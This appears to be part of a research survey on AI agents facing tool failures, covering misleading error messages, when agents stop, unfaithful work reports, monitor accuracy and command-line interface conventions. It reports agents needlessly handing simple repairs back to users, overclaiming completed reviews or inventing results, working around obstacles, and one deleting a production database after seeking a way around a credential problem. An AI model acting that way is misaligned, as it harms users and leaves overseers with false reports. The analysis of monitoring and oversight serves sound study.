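Xu and Wu then tested how agents respond to such messages. They took tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with working simulated services, and replayed each one up to a chosen tool call. They made that call fail, saved the state of the services, and let agents continue from that state with different error texts. They built 168 scenarios, 24 for each of seven types of failure, and ran each scenario three times with every combination of six error texts and five OpenAI models, for a total of 15,120 trials. The agents had no terminal, browser or clock. A trial counted as a recovery if the services ended the turn in the same state as after a correct solution.

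In one scenario, an agent tries to create a support ticket and learns that it is no longer logged in. It had logged in earlier in the conversation, so it already has the login details, and the service's login tool is on its list. It only has to call that tool and then repeat the failed call. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the models recovered from an expired login:

| Model | Cause and terminal command | Cause only | Cause and name of login tool |
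|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58 | 76 | 85 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57 | 92 | 89 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 46 | 85 | 82 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | 75 | 75 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 57 | 83 | 88 |
| Mean | 45 | 82 | 84 |

Adding the terminal command cut the average recovery rate from 82% to 45%. Agents recovered more often, in 61% of trials, when the message was only "Operation failed."

The loss was 18 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 69 for GPT-6 Astra, the largest GPT-6 model. Astra recovered in four of its 72 trials with the command. In 48 of the other 68, it left the repair to the user in its final message, for instance by asking them to sign in again. A user who received such a message would reasonably believe that the agent needed their help.

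The title's claim about the most capable agents depends heavily on Astra. The other four models lost between 18 and 39 points. GPT-6 Luna, the smallest of its generation, lost more than the older GPT-5.5. All five models come from one company, so the pattern may not hold for other companies' models.

Xu and Wu suggest that newer models take written instructions more literally. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* fits this explanation, since it describes Astra as more sensitive to instructions in the files it reads and more likely to stop and ask where a user might expect it to continue. Provencher, in *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra*, also warns that Astra "takes your boundaries seriously" and may stop unnecessarily. Neither source discusses error messages. OpenAI also offers a prompt that tells the model to persist until the task is complete. Xu and Wu didn't test this prompt, which might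 have reduced the loss.

The test used the command from Reddit MCP Buddy in every expired-login scenario, even when the failing service was a ticket system. An agent might sensibly distrust and ignore an instruction to log in to Reddit in order to create a ticket, but that would not be a good reason to ignore the ticket system's own login tool. A command that matched the service might have produced a larger or smaller loss.

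### Rate limits and missing permissions

The wording of the error message hardly mattered when the mistake was in the agent's call. For example, if the agent had sent "40 gallons" where a tool expected a number, it could find the mistake by looking at what it had sent. For the four types of failure like this, recovery with every message stayed within four points of recovery with "Operation failed."

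The other three types were an expired login, a rate limit and a missing permission, where the service rejected one tool although the agent was still logged in. An agent can't find these causes by rereading its call. The table shows average recovery in per cent across the five models:

| Error text | Expired login | Missing permission | Rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 61 | 0 | 59 |
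| Cause only | 82 | 0 | 5 |
| Cause and a general step | 84 | 28 | 6 |
| Cause and the right tool to call | 84 | 53 | 88 |
| Cause and a wrong tool to call | 81 | 0 | 66 |
| Cause and a step outside the agent's tools | 45 | 0 | 8 |

For rate limits, the general step was "Wait before retrying." Agents recovered in 6% of these trials, compared with 88% when the message named the call, as in "Wait a few seconds and call place_order again". But the general instruction to wait can't have lowered recovery much, because agents recovered in only 5% of trials when the message gave the cause alone. Learning that there was a rate limit was enough to make most agents stop. When the message was "Operation failed.", many agents tried again and succeeded.

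Retrying worked because the experiment never made the agents wait. The simulated service rejected one call and accepted the next, however soon it came. According to GitHub's *Rate limit errors*, callers of the real service should stop sending requests for a time, and if the response specifies a delay, they shouldn't retry until it has passed. The 88% therefore shows that agents will call again when the error message specifies which call to make. The experiment didn't test whether they would have waited long enough, and without a clock they probably couldn't have.

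GitHub's sentence was also meant to help agents, so such messages aren't always simply left over from human users. In April 2026, danmoseley's *Improve rate limit error messages for AI agents* reported that GitHub's MCP server told agents to retry "later" after certain rate limits but left out the delay, because a software library had dropped it. danmoseley's proposed code change, *errors*, gives the delay if GitHub supplies one, as in "Retry after 47s", and otherwise uses "Wait before retrying." The change was meant to stop agents from retrying immediately and using up more of their allowance.

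The version with a number is much more useful to an agent that can wait, such as a coding agent that can run `sleep 47`. However, one reviewer of danmoseley's change pointed out that the delay could be an hour, and Claude Code doesn't let an ordinary command run that long. The same reviewer suggested adding the exact time the limit ends, because a duration becomes misleading if the agent's session pauses and resumes later. For agents without a terminal, the application can provide a tool that waits, a pattern OpenAI describes for GPT-6.

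### Changing the message or deleting the step

Instead of asking for a step outside the server, an error message can name one of the server's own tools, which every caller can use. After an expired login, naming the login tool raised recovery from 45% to 84%. Agents did almost as well when the message gave only the cause, so most of that gain comes from removing the command. Naming the tool helped more with missing permissions, where giving only the cause led to 0% recovery. After an expired login, it also slightly reduced the average number of tool calls, from 3.25 to 2.89.

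The terminal command may still be useful to a person, so a message could name the login tool first and then give the command for users to run. Xu and Wu didn't test a message with both.

For the 50 credential messages that have no repair tool, the server can prompt the user directly. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* describes how a server sends the client a request to show the user a form or the address of a web page. Passwords and access keys must go through the web page so that they never reach the model. After the user agrees to open the page, the client repeats the original call, and the server checks whether the user has finished. The client must declare in each request that it supports elicitation, so the server can detect whether this option is available, but someone still has to be there to answer.

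Agent developers usually can't change other people's servers, but they can edit an error message before the model reads it. With a short prompt, Xu and Wu had GPT-6 Luna delete every sentence that tells the caller what to do next and leave the rest unchanged. When the original message asked for a terminal command, this raised average recovery from 45% to 82%, the same as when the message gave only the cause. Processing all 949 survey messages that contained a step cost nine cents.

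This filter suits a service whose login tool the agent can use. For rate limits and missing permissions, it would delete the one sentence that helps, since agents rarely or never recovered when the message gave only the cause. It would also delete a command that only the user can run, so the agent could not pass it on. The filter is also less exact on real messages than in the experiment. Among 764 survey messages where the step could be separated from the cause, Luna removed the step from 752 but left the rest of the text unchanged in only 548. A harness that uses such a filter should keep the original message and show it to the user if the agent stops.

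### When an agent should stop

Xu and Wu count a trial as a failure if the agent stops to ask the user, even if a ten-second answer would have let the agent finish the job. That is a reasonable measure of what an agent can do alone, but it is too harsh as a measure of good behaviour, because some failures require a person to resolve them.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, studied the opposite mistake. They gave eight models software repair tasks and added obstacles, such as source files that the agent had no permission to change. In 98.6% of runs with an obstacle that only outside help could remove, the agent gathered enough evidence to know it needed that help, after about seven or eight steps on average. It then made an average of 38.9 more tool calls, and 34.0% of runs used up their budget of 80 steps. Some agents also tried to get around the obstacle in ways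 they shouldn't have.

These agents could already end a run by reporting their work as unverified. Adding a tool named `escalate_to_human`, with instructions to use it for problems the agent couldn't solve, cut the share of runs that exhausted the budget to 6.7%. But in ten runs with the tool, agents escalated temporary faults that a retry would have cleared. Mehan found a similar trade-off in 21 failures from real MCP servers, where stopping was safe every time but never completed the task.

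Whether stopping is justified depends on what the agent would have to do to continue. The case for stopping is weak in Xu and Wu's expired-login scenarios, because the agent had already logged in during the same conversation and logging in again with the same details would have given it no new access. The same models usually logged in again when nobody mentioned a terminal. Astra protected nothing by stopping, and it left the user with an unnecessary task.

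Stopping is much easier to defend when the problem is a missing permission. A service that accepts an agent's login but refuses one particular tool may be enforcing a limit that somebody set on purpose. In the experiment, logging in again happened to remove the restriction, but an agent told only the cause of the error couldn't have known that. Its 0% recovery rate is what one would want from a careful agent. The agent at PocketOS, by contrast, deleted a production database after looking for a way around a credential problem. Even when the message named the login tool, stopping was defensible if the agent couldn't tell whether its user wanted the restriction lifted.

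Whether an agent can follow a rate-limit error depends on whether it can wait. An agent that can't wait should stop, because calling again at once breaks the service's rules and may use up more of the user's allowance. If the agent can wait and knows for how long, it has little reason to involve a person. Stopping is a small problem in a chat, where the user can type "try again" a minute later, but it leaves an overnight task unfinished until morning.

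The agent should also stop when it gets one of the 50 credential messages without a repair tool. A message like "Please run: reddit-mcp-buddy --auth" can be what the user needs, provided the agent passes on the command instead of reporting only that authentication failed.

When handing over a task, the agent should also tell the user how far it got. Chen and colleagues had a model grade 3,149 requests for help that agents submitted in their experiment. Almost all explained the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7% only partly described the agent's progress. Someone who restores access to a file needs to know which changes the agent has already saved and whether it has tested them, so Chen and colleagues recommend that the escalation tool prompt the agent for both.

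## What the failures have in common and how they weaken oversight

An agent bases its report on the command output it sees, and a failure can be lost before the agent sees it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) describes an agent that checked a project with Biome, a program that finds errors and formatting mistakes in JavaScript code. The agent filtered the output to lines containing "Checked", which left only "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." It then reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error and showed that Biome can print the same summary line alongside errors.

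If the formatting error was there the first time, Biome printed it and presumably returned a failure code. The filter removed the message and probably the code too. The harness passed on one harmless line, the model mistook it for Biome's verdict, and the user read "All clean." Once the filter had run, the only way to recover the error downstream was to run Biome again.

The eight kinds of failure described so far lose their signal at different points on this path:

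| Failure | Where the signal is lost | What the agent sees | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt waits for typed input | In the harness, which returns no output until the command ends | A stall | The harness, when its time limit runs out |
| An option such as `--force` skips a confirmation | In the command, before anyone reads what it will delete | Success | Someone who reads the plan first, or an owner who gets an email about the deletion |
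| A run expects someone to watch it | On a screen display that a background run lacks | A stall | A monitor that asks the run for its status |
| Output waits in a buffer | In the program's memory | A stall | Anyone who checks its processor use or saved files |
| A warning never arrives | In the program's terminal test, a discarded stream or a cut | Success or an empty result | Someone who runs the command at a terminal or has the full log |
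| An exit code hides a failure | In the shell | Success or an empty result | An agent that checks the resulting files |
| A web API misreads a query | In the server | Success or an empty result | The vendor, or a harness that repeats the query without the filter |
| An error message asks for an impossible step | Nowhere, but the advice doesn't suit the agent | An error | The user, who gets a needless request for help |

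Stalls are the easiest failures to deal with, because reaching a time limit shows that something may be wrong. When a result looks like success, the agent has no reason to check it again. Someone can usually still notice the failure, but only by checking something other than the text the command returned, such as the files, the process or the plan.

### Whether better models help

Stronger models handle some of these failures well but handle others no better than weaker models do. The strongest models in *QuoteBench* passed every task once they knew about the extra shell. When Li and colleagues also added advice on how to quote the command, the strongest models' scores changed little, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose by 25 percentage points.

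In *SilentProbe*, by contrast, no model found an accepted department name, because the vendor hadn't published the list. Another service in the study accepts only standard language codes and doesn't say so, yet every model wrote `en`, `es` or `fr` without help. Li and colleagues explain that these codes are common knowledge, so the models had learned them in training. A model must get the accepted values from training or some other source, so greater capability can't make up for a list that only the vendor has.

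Error messages that ask for impossible steps fit this explanation less well. The agents in Xu and Wu's experiment had everything they needed to log in again, and the extra instruction did the most harm to GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model tested. Xu and Wu cite two other studies from 2026 in which larger or more capable models were more easily influenced by instructions in the text they read.

The agent also lacks some information that it could get with one more command. A better model might help here, if it checks more often.

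### How long a failure stays hidden

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines when command-line agents go wrong and when the error becomes visible. The researchers collected runs of seven models in three harnesses on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks that automated tests grade by the final state of the system. After they dropped incomplete runs, 1,794 remained, of which 1,184 had failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each run, and two people checked them against the full record.

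Three steps were marked in every failed run: the decisive error, the point of no return (after which the agent never got back on track), and the first outward sign of trouble. The medians were about steps 7, 12 and 16, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. Agents had little time to recover. The median gap between the decisive error and the point of no return was one step, and 39% of failed runs had no gap. The point of no return can only be identified in hindsight, because it means that the agent did not recover, even if recovery was still possible.

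In one run, GPT-5 had to find a Git repository and build a website inside it. At step 2, it ran a command meant to find the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing, GPT-5 proceeded as if it had worked, and it built the whole site in the wrong folder. The first error in the published excerpt appeared at step 23, when Git failed to add the files.

Zhao and colleagues say that the `cd` failed silently. More likely it succeeded. Anyone can try a shortened version in a folder that contains no repository:

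`cd "$(dirname "$(find . -name .git | head -1)")"; echo $?`

This prints 0. The search finds nothing, `dirname` turns the empty result into `.`, the current folder, and `cd` stays there. Running `pwd`, which prints the current folder, would have exposed the mistake. The excerpt shows no output from two Git commands at step 6, but Git normally prints an error outside a repository, so GPT-5 may have had an earlier warning that the excerpt doesn't show.

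Zhao and colleagues attribute 30.7% of the decisive errors to false premises like this one, more than to any other cause. In 57.9% of the errors, including those, the agent ignored, misread or didn't check available information. A lack of knowledge or skill accounts for 32.8%.

These figures don't show how many failures began with a silent tool, because an agent can also form a false premise from a visible error. A Gemini agent read `sudo: not found` as a sign that it lacked permission, although it was apparently already running as the administrator and didn't need `sudo`. The figures could also undercount silent failures, because the study left out runs that timed out, which presumably included many of the hangs. The models are about a year old or older, so current ones may fail less often on these tasks.

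Agents also sometimes fail to respond in time to error signals they can see. Failed and successful runs contained error signals about equally often (72% and 74%). Agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs, but in only 37% of the failed ones before it was too late. Some of that gap may exist because the successful runs had easier tasks, where the right response is more obvious.

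### Reports that are wrong in good faith

An agent reports in good faith if its account matches the output it received, even when the account is false. For example, if a server ignores an agent's range filter and the agent passes on the resulting count of vice presidents, the agent has not been dishonest, but its user has the wrong number.

Yang and colleagues sampled 435 work reports from real coding sessions and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or didn't support. That figure probably excludes most good-faith errors, because a report that agrees with a misleading record counts as faithful.

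It can also be too generous to assume that an agent reports in good faith. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files in tasks such as a security audit. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a full review or didn't mention that it had skipped files. The interface was not to blame, because the tools worked and the agent's transcript showed which files it had opened. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be demanding and warn against applying these rates to all agents' work. In a follow-up with six Claude and GPT models, the more capable ones were no more honest about incomplete reviews.

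A user often can't tell which kind of error they have hit. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 coding sessions, describes a user who asked an agent to confirm that a feature worked. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place and the whole chain was complete. The user then tried the feature and got a database error about a missing column. The researchers recorded the cause as undetermined.

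A supervisor can catch an overclaim by comparing the agent's report with the transcript, and software can do much of this. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. But this comparison misses a good-faith error, because the transcript contains the same mistake.

### Monitors that read the same transcript

A monitor, whether a person or another model, usually works from the agent's transcript, so it doesn't have evidence that a tool never returned. Yang and colleagues collected 395 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. For 56 of these claims, the records didn't establish the relevant facts well enough to classify the error.

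Inspecting the agent's commands doesn't necessarily reveal these failures. ShellCheck, a program that finds mistakes in shell commands, flagged only 34.6% of the commands that the extra shell broke in *QuoteBench*, because each command was well formed as written.

Zhao and colleagues tested a live monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read the beginning of a run and judged whether the run had already passed the point of no return. It caught 18.2% of such cases when it had only the task's name and 28.8% when it also had the main requirements. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it flagged fewer than one failure in ten before the point of no return. Adding the requirements roughly doubled the detection rate for false premises, from 15% to 32%. The monitor therefore missed some cases because it lacked a description of the goal, which its operator can easily supply.

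Monitors can also fail when they have the evidence. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations and had five models judge whether the agent had done what the customer asked. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no judge did better than 0.65, even with the full task specification. Advani found that confident closing messages, such as an assurance that a refund had gone through, swayed the judges. The judges included GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are old. Results from Yang and colleagues suggest that a current model does much better when it checks each claim against the records, but it can't do this when no record exists.

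Independent checks by the customer look more promising as a second source of evidence. Among failed conversations, agents falsely claimed success in 45% of airline cases and 47% of retail cases, but in only 3% of telecom cases, where the simulated customer could check the result. Telecom support also differs from airline bookings in other ways, and Advani says more settings where customers can check are needed to establish the cause.

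### Checkpoints that don't reach a person

Several checkpoints in the earlier cases seemed to require a person's approval but could be passed without it. Terraform's `-auto-approve` skips the confirmation prompt, Prisma's consent variable lets the agent itself state that its user consented, and a script can answer the requests that METR's Hawk assigns to an approver called `human`.

Meanwhile, people get questions they don't need to answer. GPT-6 Astra, for example, usually asked its user to fix an expired login when the error message suggested a terminal command. Each request takes some attention, and Anthropic's testers rejected fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts.

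As approvals become automatic, the final report becomes the main checkpoint. Yang and colleagues note that developers who hand off a task often return to a report instead of following each step. When users caught a false claim, sorting it out took a median of three further messages and nearly six minutes of recorded agent time. These figures are modest, but they cover only the errors users noticed.

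### Evaluation scores that measure a broken tool

People also oversee AI systems by testing them before release, and a broken tool can distort the result. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from published evaluations. In some, errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks, and supplying a missing tool often raised performance by over 10%. Some of those errors were surely the agents' own mistakes rather than faults in the tools. A low score caused by broken tools is particularly misleading in a test of dangerous abilities, because it may reassure a developer about a model that would succeed with working ones.

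*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find such problems. The researchers wrote prompts, called scanners, for four kinds of flaw and refined them on one set of transcripts. They then used GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to run the final versions on separate transcripts. People graded 742 of the results on a scale from 0 (no evidence of a flaw) to 3 (a flaw that changes whether agents pass).

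The table gives each scanner's F1 score, which combines the share of flaws it found with the share of its alarms that were right. A perfect scanner would score 1.

| Flaw in the benchmark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Cases confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents can pass by guessing | 0.74 | 0.54 | 19 |
| The answer is accessible | 0.50 | 0.50 | 62 |
| The answer format is unclear | 0.30 | 0.37 | 20 |
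| A tool or the environment is broken | 0.27 | 0.14 | 10 |

Broken tools were the hardest to identify. Mohl and colleagues suggest this may be because command failures of some kind were common, and a scanner needed to know how the benchmark was meant to work to tell which ones mattered. For example, CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, deliberately leaves out some software packages for the agent to install. GPT-5.4 often reported the missing packages as a fault. It found an estimated 74% of the real tool failures, but only 16% of the failures it reported were real. These figures are rough because there were only ten confirmed cases.

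The scanners did find real flaws, some of which raise scores instead of lowering them. In CORE-Bench, one task asked for the labels on a plot, which the agent could read in the source code without running anything. Other tasks rejected "light blue" because the expected answer was "blue". Command timeouts and failed calls to an image model also hindered agents, but the many installation problems made these faults harder to see.

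*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) treats "Can I trust that the evaluation worked as intended?" as a research question that logs can help answer. Logs can help only when a fault leaves a trace. Mohl and colleagues acknowledge that their scanners can't find problems that aren't observable in the transcript, such as some faults in the scoring or the test environment. The human graders could consult the benchmark's code, but they too could easily have missed a tool that silently returned the wrong data.

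### Scripts and build servers met these faults first

An experienced system administrator might object that none of this is new. Scripts have run unattended for decades, and so have build servers, which compile and test software after each change. Both have run into hanging prompts, lost exit codes and delayed output. Many of the remedies were designed for them, including `pipefail`, `PYTHONUNBUFFERED` and Terraform's `-input=false`. Slack first fixed its hanging menus for the sake of automated builds. On this view, agents mostly need the settings that a well-run build server already has.

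The usual reply is that a script follows fixed rules, whereas an agent infers what is missing. If a people search wrongly returns nothing, a script records zero. In *SilentProbe*, models that received such an empty result sometimes gave their users an invented figure.

The evidence only partly supports this reply. A script containing GPT-5's `cd` command would also have built the website in the wrong folder, and by default a Bash script carries on after a command fails. Agents and automated builds differ more in what they do after an error. When `git add` fails, a build server normally stops and marks the build as failed. In the runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, only 18% of failing agents stopped soon after the point of no return. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed success based on made-up evidence, usually at or after that point. A script can also print "done" after a failure,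 but only if its author wrote that line.

Agents also use inference to recover from failures that would stop a script. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered. Mehan examined 21 failed calls to MCP servers to see what ordinary software could learn from them. The machine-readable fields showed that something had failed in 18 of the calls, but never gave the specific cause or a repair that software could carry out. The explanation was more often in the accompanying prose, which agents can read but most scripts can't. Making agents behave more like scripts would therefore prevent some invented results, but also some recoveries.

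Running commands that nobody has tried before may cause as much harm as agents' bad inferences. A build server runs the same commands every day, so once somebody fixes a hanging prompt, it stays fixed. An agent writes new commands for each task, and its user may see only the summary. None of these studies exposed scripts and agents to the same faults, so it is unclear how much of the harm comes from each cause.

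## Interface conventions for agents and the evidence for them

Agents often run commands that nobody has tried unattended, so it helps if tools follow rules that hold for any command. Several programmers published sets of such rules in 2026, and the sets overlap a good deal:

| Convention | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Never prompt without a terminal; return an error that names the missing option | Commands that wait for typed input |
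| Return structured output with a `warnings` field | Warnings that appear only at a terminal or get cut off |
| Document what each exit code means | Codes that mix failures with ordinary outcomes |
| State in each error whether a retry is safe and what has already changed | Blind retries after a timeout |
| Offer a dry run | Destructive commands that people approve without seeing the effects |
| Make commands safe to repeat | Duplicate servers and other side effects of retrying |

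Some remedies from earlier cases take the same approach, including Inspect's launch and done records, lists of accepted values in a schema, and error messages that name a tool the agent can call.

### A failed deployment, before and after

CLI Agent Spec gives the example of an agent that deploys an update to a staging system. The command times out after 30 seconds and returns exit code 1, which could mean that nothing happened or that the update is half finished. The agent retries and deploys the update twice.

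Suppose the update covers two servers, and the first already has the new version when time runs out. A typical tool might print `Error: timed out` and return 1. A tool that follows CLI Agent Spec would return 10, the specification's code for a timeout, with a response along these lines:

`{"ok": false, "data": null, "error": {"code": "TIMEOUT", "retryable": false, "detail": "web-1 updated, web-2 not updated"}, "warnings": ["web-1 and web-2 run different versions"], "meta": {}}`

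Every response has the same five fields, so an agent can find the warnings without searching text. From this response, the agent can tell that it should check `web-2` first.

Most of the problem disappears if the command is safe to repeat. A second run would then find `web-1` up to date and change only `web-2`. The CLI Spec (2026), a shorter set of rules, applies this idea to starting a server that is already running. The command should report success, because an agent that gets an error may try to fix a problem that doesn't exist. But if the agent asks for a database with 4 GB of memory and a database with the same name already exists with 8 GB, the command should return an error.

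Sometimes a tool can't distinguish a retry from a second request. Two identical messages to a customer may be a mistake or intentional. TestSprite, a software testing service, lets the caller attach a key to a command that changes something, and its server discards repeats with the same key. Dify's *error handling and retries for agents* describes another approach, where the tool labels each command as read, write or destructive. An agent's developer can then turn off automatic retries for everything except reads.

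A dry run helps before the first attempt, but the term covers two different checks. `terraform plan` checks the request against existing resources. Poehnelt's *You Need to Rewrite Your CLI for AI Agents* describes a command-line tool for Google Workspace whose `--dry-run` option checks the request on the user's machine without contacting Google. This local check catches malformed requests but can't show what a deletion would remove. The request that deleted PocketOS's database was well formed, so a local check would have let it through.

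### CLI Agent Spec and the CLI Spec

CLI Agent Spec lists 74 ways in which command-line tools fail agents and 158 requirements for preventing them, according to *CLI Agent Spec*, an independent review by API Evangelist. The spec also scores 12 frameworks for building command-line tools, none of which covers more than 59% of the failures. The project dates from March 2026 and had six stars on GitHub when API Evangelist reviewed it. One person maintains it, and nobody else has adopted it yet, according to the review.

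API Evangelist considers the catalogue of failures the most durable part and suggests that teams use it as a test plan. This is reasonable, but some entries are wrong about details, such as where output is buffered, so teams should reproduce each failure before designing around it.

The specification's most distinctive idea is a table of reserved exit codes from 0 to 13. These are some of the entries in CLI Agent Spec's *Schema*:

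| Code | Meaning | Retry? | Changes already made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | General error | Depends | Unknown |
| 2 | Partial failure | No | Some |
| 3 | Invalid argument | Yes, after fixing it | None |
| 6 | Conflict | No | None |
| 10 | Timeout | Yes | Some |
| 11 | Rate limit | Yes, after the delay | None |

Most tools return 1 for all of these, so the table would be a clear improvement if tools followed it. But its published versions are inconsistent. API Evangelist found that exit code 3 meant a partial failure in the machine-readable file. An agent that relied on the table above would retry immediately after such a failure, even though some of the work was already complete.

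The entry for timeouts also conflicts with a rule on the same page that a command must declare a failure non-retryable if it may have left partial changes. An agent that relies on the code alone would therefore retry the half-finished deployment, which is the mistake the specification was meant to prevent.

CLI Agent Spec also tells agents to assume success if `ok` is false but the exit code is zero. This assumption is usually wrong in a pipeline, because the zero comes from a later program such as `tail`.

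The project includes a benchmark in which a model attempts five tasks, once with a tool that follows the rules and once with a poor one. Over three runs, the model got 14 of 15 tasks right with the good tool and 8 of 15 with the poor one, according to API Evangelist's review. The good tool also used 25% to 47% fewer tokens, depending on the run. Five tasks from the specification's own repository are too few to estimate the benefit for real tools.

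Ruben Jongejan's *The CLI Spec* (2026) reached version 0.1 in April 2026. It refers to seven principles but lists six, and names four tools that follow them. Its repository had five commits and no releases that month.

The CLI Spec doesn't reserve exit codes. A failing command returns any non-zero code and prints a JSON message to standard error with the kind of failure, such as `auth`. This keeps errors out of the data, but a caller can easily lose them. One of the specification's own examples shows how:

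`mytool list 2>/dev/null | jq '.[0].name'`

If the user's login has expired, this line discards the error message and the tool's exit code. `jq` receives no input, prints nothing and returns zero. If the tool instead printed CLI Agent Spec's five-field response to standard output, the same `jq` filter would fail visibly, because it expects a list.

Agent-First CLI has 16 principles of its own, and individual products number their exit codes as they like. TestSprite and CLI Agent Spec both use exit code 6 for a conflict, but TestSprite says to retry it and CLI Agent Spec says not to. An agent therefore has to read each tool's documentation before it can act on a code, and it may not know that the documentation exists.

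### Rebuilding a tool or adding options

Poehnelt designed the Google Workspace tool for agents from the start. An ordinary tool might need ten separate options to create a spreadsheet, and those options can't express nested settings. The Google tool takes one `--json` option, whose value has the same structure as a request to Google's own API. An agent can run `gws schema` to get a description of any request, including its parameters and the permissions it needs. The tool also rejects mistakes that agents make but people rarely do, such as giving a file path that leads out of the working folder (`../../.ssh`).

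Speakeasy, by contrast, adapted a widely used tool for agents instead of replacing it. The tool generates code libraries from API descriptions, and its guided prompts and progress displays blocked agents. Speakeasy's *Making your CLI agent-friendly* (2026) explains that developers and automated builds relied on the tool, so the company added options such as `--skip-interactive` and `--output json` and left the prompts on by default. Mistral AI's *Spaces* describes similar changes, which gave every interactive input an equivalent option and, by the company's account, took nothing away from people.

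The two sides are closer than Poehnelt's title suggests. Poehnelt advises keeping the colours, prompts and convenient options for people, and accepts that most teams don't have the resources for two separate tools. The two sides still disagree about how much an agent has to know in advance. An agent that omits Speakeasy's `--skip-interactive` still gets stuck, so the company distributes instruction files that explain the options to agents. Speakeasy says these files significantly improved task completion in its tests but gives no figures. If a program checks for a terminal before it prompts, as Slack's now does, an agent can avoid a hang without such a file.

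Poehnelt's approach has a weakness too, because the JSON normally sits inside single quotes on a command line, and an apostrophe in a spreadsheet's title ends the string early. Tools could avoid this by also accepting the JSON in a file. Poehnelt writes that agents prefer JSON but gives no measurements, and in the small trial in *QuoteBench*, two models did worse with structured fields than with ordinary commands.

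### Detecting a missing terminal or detecting an agent

A tool that behaves differently for people and agents has to detect which is calling it. The CLI Spec relies on the terminal test, so tools use tables and colours at a terminal and JSON everywhere else. The test works for scripts and for agents the tool's author has never heard of. It fails if the harness provides a pseudo-terminal, as Gemini CLI does. It also can't distinguish an agent from a script, which Prisma has to do to block agents from resetting a database.

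The alternative is an environment variable, a named value that a program passes on to the programs it starts. Claude Code sets `CLAUDECODE=1` for the commands it runs. magarcia's *your test output is burning tokens* describes how developers at the software company Buffer began using this variable. They had wanted agents to include an option in their test commands that shortens the output, but agents didn't do so reliably. The project's test settings now check the variable, so the output is short however the agent writes the command.

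But agents have no common environment variable to identify themselves. Some set `AGENT`, while Vercel, a web hosting company, promotes `AI_AGENT`, and many agents have their own variable. The library *is-ai-agent* checks for both general names, then a long list of specific ones. Its author, sdairs, writes that no standard signal exists yet and that only a few of the smaller open-source agents seem to have adopted `AGENT`. Tools also interpret the same variable differently. Bun, a JavaScript toolkit, shortens its test output if `AGENT` is set to 1, but *is-ai-agent* accepts that variable only if its value is the name of an agent on its list.

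Detection can also mistake a person for an agent. Vercel's library treats `COPILOT_GITHUB_TOKEN` as a sign of GitHub Copilot, although a programmer might have set that login token for another purpose.

The terminal test is the better way to decide whether to prompt, because a tool shouldn't wait for an answer from any unattended caller, whether or not it is an agent. An agent variable can cover agents that run in a pseudo-terminal, which the terminal test misses. For extra safeguards like Prisma's, the variable is the only option, and a tool that fails to recognise an agent is no less safe than it was without the safeguard. A tool shouldn't treat either signal as consent, though bosshogg does so when it finds no terminal.

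### Command line or MCP

Instead of running commands, an agent can call typed tools, which are named functions with declared parameters. MCP servers offer tools in this form. The agent doesn't have to quote anything for a shell, and the operator can decide exactly which functions it may call. The command line, however, lets the agent combine programs freely, and models have been trained extensively on it. The coding agent SWE-agent (2024) gave models specialised tools for working on code, while its successor, mini-SWE-agent (2025), offers only Bash.

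Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, compared five interfaces using Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They used 174 tasks from TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company with chat, file storage and project-tracking services, and 480 from APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law. The scores give partial credit for unfinished tasks:

| Interface | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
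|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools | 44.9% | 45.3% | 41.1% | 39.8% |
| Typed tools, called from a program the agent writes | 52.9% | 45.1% | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Bash | 69.4% | 67.1% | 48.5% | 44.6% |
| Bash and typed tools | 67.2% | 66.3% | 47.2% | 45.5% |
| Bash and a library of tools the agent writes | 67.1% | 66.4% | 46.9% | 45.9% |

Bash alone beat typed tools in all four comparisons and cost less each time. With Opus 4.8 on TheAgentCompany, using Bash alone cut the average cost per task from $1.20 to $0.37. Adding typed tools to Bash made no detectable difference to the scores.

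The gap on TheAgentCompany is large partly because the typed tools used there don't cover everything an agent can reach from a shell. The benchmark comes without typed tools, so Mak and colleagues wrote 60. APEX-Agents has its own MCP servers, so it provides better evidence on the dispute. Bash led there by only 6.2 percentage points on average, and all five interfaces scored about the same in corporate law.

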